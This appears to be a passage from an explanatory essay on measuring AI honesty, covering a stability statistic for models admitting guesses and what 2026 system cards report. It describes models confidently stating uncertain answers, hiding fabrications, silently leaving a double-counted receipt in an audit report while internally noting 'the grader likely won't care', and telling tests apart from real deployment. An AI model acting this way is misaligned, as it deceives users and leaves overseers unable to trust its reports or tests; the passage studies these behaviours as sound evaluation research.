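κ is 0 if the model in effect tosses the same biased coin for every question, and 1 if it always answers a given question the same way. Suppose the original medical model admits 20% of its guesses and 60% of those admissions flip, so κ is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. After training it admits 55%, and 18% of those flip, so κ is 1 − 0.18/0.45 = 0.6. The higher rate of admissions alone would have cut the flip rate from 60% to 34%. The rest of the fall, from 34% to 18%, means the model's admissions now depend more on the question and less on chance.

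If training produced a general disposition, admissions should become more stable in medicine as well as code, and under rewording as well as resampling. If they survived resampling but not rewording, they would probably depend on how the question is phrased. The admission rate matters too, because a model that always admits the same 55% of its guesses and hides the other 45% has a κ of 1. For the noise test, the developers should compare only questions on which both models start out equally likely to admit the guess.

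Some of the flips may also be due to random sampling. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and denies it, although nothing in the program favours deception. The developers should therefore record the probabilities of the honest and dishonest answers, as Yuan and colleagues did, as well as the answer the model gave.

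All these disturbances stay close to the original prompt. A model can give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question about drug doses and still lie to an important client, so stability adds only a little support for the claim about untested circumstances. Yuan and colleagues also asked models what they would recommend, which may differ from what the models would do.

### Internal measures in system cards

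When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a long document about its abilities and risks. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic has used internal measures mainly to look for problems that a model's visible behaviour might hide. It describes several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, as practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6.

The main honesty tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 are behavioural, and include MASK and a set of factual questions. On the factual questions, the model was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but also gave more wrong answers where it could have abstained. Anthropic also reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

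Another Claude model investigated transcripts with the tool that puts activations into words. When Opus 5 made up facts, its activations sometimes represented them as fabrications. In an expense audit whose prompt never mentioned grading, Opus 5 wrote in its visible reasoning that it would point out a double-counted receipt. But the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", and the final report included the double-counted total without a note.

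Anthropic ran this analysis on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and largely on an early version of the model, so the findings can't show how often the released model does such things. The tool's descriptions could also be wrong, and in these examples Anthropic read activations without altering them. The examples are reasonable evidence that Opus 5's statements can differ from its internal states, but they include no comparison of the model before and after honesty training.

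The cards also raise the worry about untested circumstances. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Opus 5 picked out real deployment data from synthetic copies 95% of the time when asked to compare them. The institute concludes that it can't be confident that good results in its tests represent how the model behaves in deployment.

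Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, a narrower claim than that the model is honest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) praises the model's alignment based on an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, in which the model had the best scores of any so far. Anthropic adds that its alignment testing "still has limits", even after expanding it to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.
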